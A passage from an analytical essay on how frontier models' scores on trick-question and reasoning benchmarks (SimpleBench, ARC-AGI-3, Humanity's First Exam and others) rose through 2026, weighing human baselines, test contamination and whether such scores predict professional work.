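The error rate fell from 58.3% to 13.4%, or by more than three quarters. Progress wasn't steady, since GPT-5.1 scored 53.2%, slightly below GPT-5.

The human score on SimpleBench is 83.7%. When Claude Fable 5 led the table, SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* was still right that people beat every model tested. By September, two models had scored higher than the people. But only nine people took part, and according to Tabbit each answered 25 questions, or 225 answers in total. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the human score would be √(0.837 × 0.163/225), or about 2.5 points. Fable 5.1's score, on 213 questions, has a standard error of up to 2.3 points, so the 2.9-point difference between the two scores has a standard error of up to about 3.4 points.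 The best models score about the same as these nine people, and a larger group of people could easily score a few points higher or lower.

This is good evidence that the failures of 2024 weren't a fixed limit. The questions are private, so models are less likely to have memorised them than a published set, although testers still have to send them to the company that runs the model. But the test conditions help the models. The standard prompt describes the model as an expert who will "always pick the most realistic answer", which is useful advice for a trick question, and the model chooses from a list of options. A user who asks about ice cubes in an ordinary conversation gives the model neither the advice nor the options.

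### Other tests that models used to fail

The ARC-AGI tests are puzzles that people can solve but that are hard for models. In April 2025, o3 scored about 3% on the second version, compared with 60% for the average person, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that an AI system has since passed the human baseline.

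That post also says people use the phrase "human baseline" loosely here. The claim that people can solve every task means only that at least two of the nine or ten people who typically tried each task solved at least part of it. The post's author knows of nobody who has solved all 120 tasks used to score AI systems. A model that scored 70% would therefore beat the average person but fall short of a "human" score of 100% that perhaps no individual has achieved.

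The third version, released in March 2026, consists of puzzle games with several levels. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model took fewer actions than people on 96% of the levels. The human figure for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, so players who got stuck don't make the comparison easier for the model. Astra used software that kept its earlier reasoning available between requests, and it might have done worse without it.

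Models have also improved on items that researchers kept because earlier models failed them. On Humanity's Last Exam, o3-mini scored 13.4% in early 2025. Tabbit reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The early scores were low partly by design, so some of this rise may only reflect that newer models make different errors.

### Why a published item makes a poor retest

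Once researchers publish a question, it can enter the training data of later models, and a correct answer may then show only that the model was trained on it. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI suspects that this happened with one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, on a set of factual questions. Developers have the same concern about their own results. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes testing how well the model could exploit known software flaws, then repeating the test with flaws from the previous three months in case the model had learned about the older ones in training.

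Writing new test questions helps, but a model may have learned the form of a question as well as its wording. Fodor makes this point about tests that keep the form and generate new numbers, and cites an estimate that familiarity with a type of task raised the scores of GPT-3 series models by about 20 percentage points.

Take a model that used to fail the car-wash question and now passes. There are at least three possible explanations, and each predicts a different result on new questions:

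- **It has memorised the answer.** It will fail when a nearby garage replaces the car wash.
- **It has learned to watch for errands that involve a car.** It will pass the garage question but fail one about something else that has to be present. For example, it may advise someone who needs a passport photo to send a friend who is going past the shop.
- **It checks what a plan needs in order to work.** It will pass all three.

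Only the third result would show a general fix. To measure it, testers should also give the fresh questions to the old model, because the fresh questions may be easier or harder than the published ones. Suppose the old model scores 40% on the published questions and 38% on fresh ones, and the new model scores 90% and 60%. The gain is 50 points on the published questions but 22 on the fresh ones. Without the old model's 38%, a tester couldn't tell whether the new model scored lower on the fresh questions because it had memorised the published ones or because the fresh ones were harder.

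### Fresh items for current models

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote the 544 questions in Google DeepMind's *Humanity’s First Exam* after studying simple mistakes that people had posted on social media. The questions come in groups of four. Each group has one original question and three that vary its wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

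The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and got every question right at least once in four tries. A stricter score counts a group of four questions only if the model answers all four correctly on every try. On this score the five models averaged 85.8%, and Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. The gap between the two ways of scoring was much larger for some other models, reaching 80 points.

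A group has four questions with four tries each, so the strict score requires 16 correct answers. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are spread at random, it should get all 16 right in only about 61% of groups (0.97¹⁶). The leading models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain groups. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of all wrong answers, across 18 models, were on visual perception questions. Extra reasoning helped much less with these than with questions about text and symbols.

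The exam is less adversarial than its selection rule suggests. Five models from earlier in 2026 tried the first question in each group four times each, and at least one of the 20 answers had to be wrong. Even if every model were right 97% of the time, about 46% of questions would meet that requirement. The newest models' high scores therefore don't prove that they have overcome a weakness, since the older models may have made only occasional errors on many of these questions.

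Other new items still show a large gap between typical and unusual cases. Since 2024, the programmer Simon Willison has tested new models by asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, and the test became so well known that people have investigated whether companies now train for it. Huxiu's *1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜* (2026) describes a new test in which nine models drew 150 words and phrases, and models then guessed what the drawings showed. Ordinary words scored between 70 and 87 points, but phrases that go against common sense scored 34 at most. Most of the guesses for "a mouse chasing a cat" were wrong.

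Huxiu attributes this to models falling back on the usual answer whenever a picture is slightly unclear, as older models did with altered riddles. That is plausible, but no people tried to guess what the drawings showed. A person who saw a rough sketch of a cat and a mouse running might also assume that the cat was chasing the mouse. The failure could be due to the drawing, the guess, or the difficulty of the task for anyone.

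Some failures are consistent. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a photograph of a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all said no on each of three tries. Random slips would rarely produce the same wrong answer nine times. But the company chose such examples to introduce its benchmark, so they don't show how often the models fail. The answer to another example is also open to dispute. The key says that a traveller entered a painting from "the bottom edge", and the models answered "the lower-left side".

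### Which weaknesses are said to persist

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey the research on such weaknesses and call some of them fundamental, meaning that they come from how models are built and trained. These include:

- losing track of updated information because earlier information interferes
- sticking to a learned pattern when the situation has changed
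- failing to work out a rule from a few examples
- giving different answers when only the order or framing of the information changes

If these weaknesses are fundamental, the newest models should still have them. Two of them can be compared with results from late 2026. The drawing test fits the claim about learned patterns, but it is only suggestive without human guesses. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the claim that difficulty working out rules limits every model. Retesting the other weaknesses on current models would be more informative than citing the original studies again.

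The survey also shows the lag that Bowman described. Song and colleagues say that models' reasoning about other people's beliefs is still brittle under small changes, but the newest model they cite as evidence is o1-mini, from 2024. They acknowledge clear progress since GPT-3, which mostly failed such tests.

Their warning that biases often return in a new context, even after a successful fix, is more useful for retesting. This is another reason to test a repaired model on questions that look quite different from the ones it used to fail.

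### Hard work and easy tricks

Results from late 2026 show that a model that can't answer a simple question about ice cubes may still be able to do advanced mathematics, though a person who failed the same question probably couldn't. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI also quotes the mathematician Noga Alon, who called a model's earlier solution of a long-open problem of Paul Erdős "an outstanding achievement".

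These results also answer one of Fodor's doubts, which was that models might solve problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by sophisticated guesswork because the answers are numerical. OpenAI put its proof of the conjecture into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so guessing the right conclusion wouldn't have been enough. A failure on a trick question can still show that a model misses unstated facts or falls back on a usual answer, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the model's ability to reason.

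Success on trick questions is an equally poor guide to ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research and marked the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its own staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the best strict score on Humanity's First Exam, averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings, and a trick question with one short answer doesn't test for these weaknesses.

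Models also did poorly on 50 professional tax assignments in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which required agents to search client records and notice issues the client had overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts. An attempt had to meet at least 95% of the marking criteria to pass, so a failed one could still contain a lot of correct work. Surge AI sells data for training models, so it has an interest in showing where they fall short.

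This supports Fodor's second premise, that benchmark scores may not predict useful work, though the evidence comes from ordinary tasks rather than adversarial ones. SimpleBench is open to the same objection. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 86.6% and 83.6% on it, but Fable passed 9.6% of its attempts at the tax assignments, twice Astra's 4.8%. With so few assignments, chance may explain part of that difference. To find out whether scores on trick questions predict performance at work, researchers would have to give many models both kinds of task and check whether the scores correlate.
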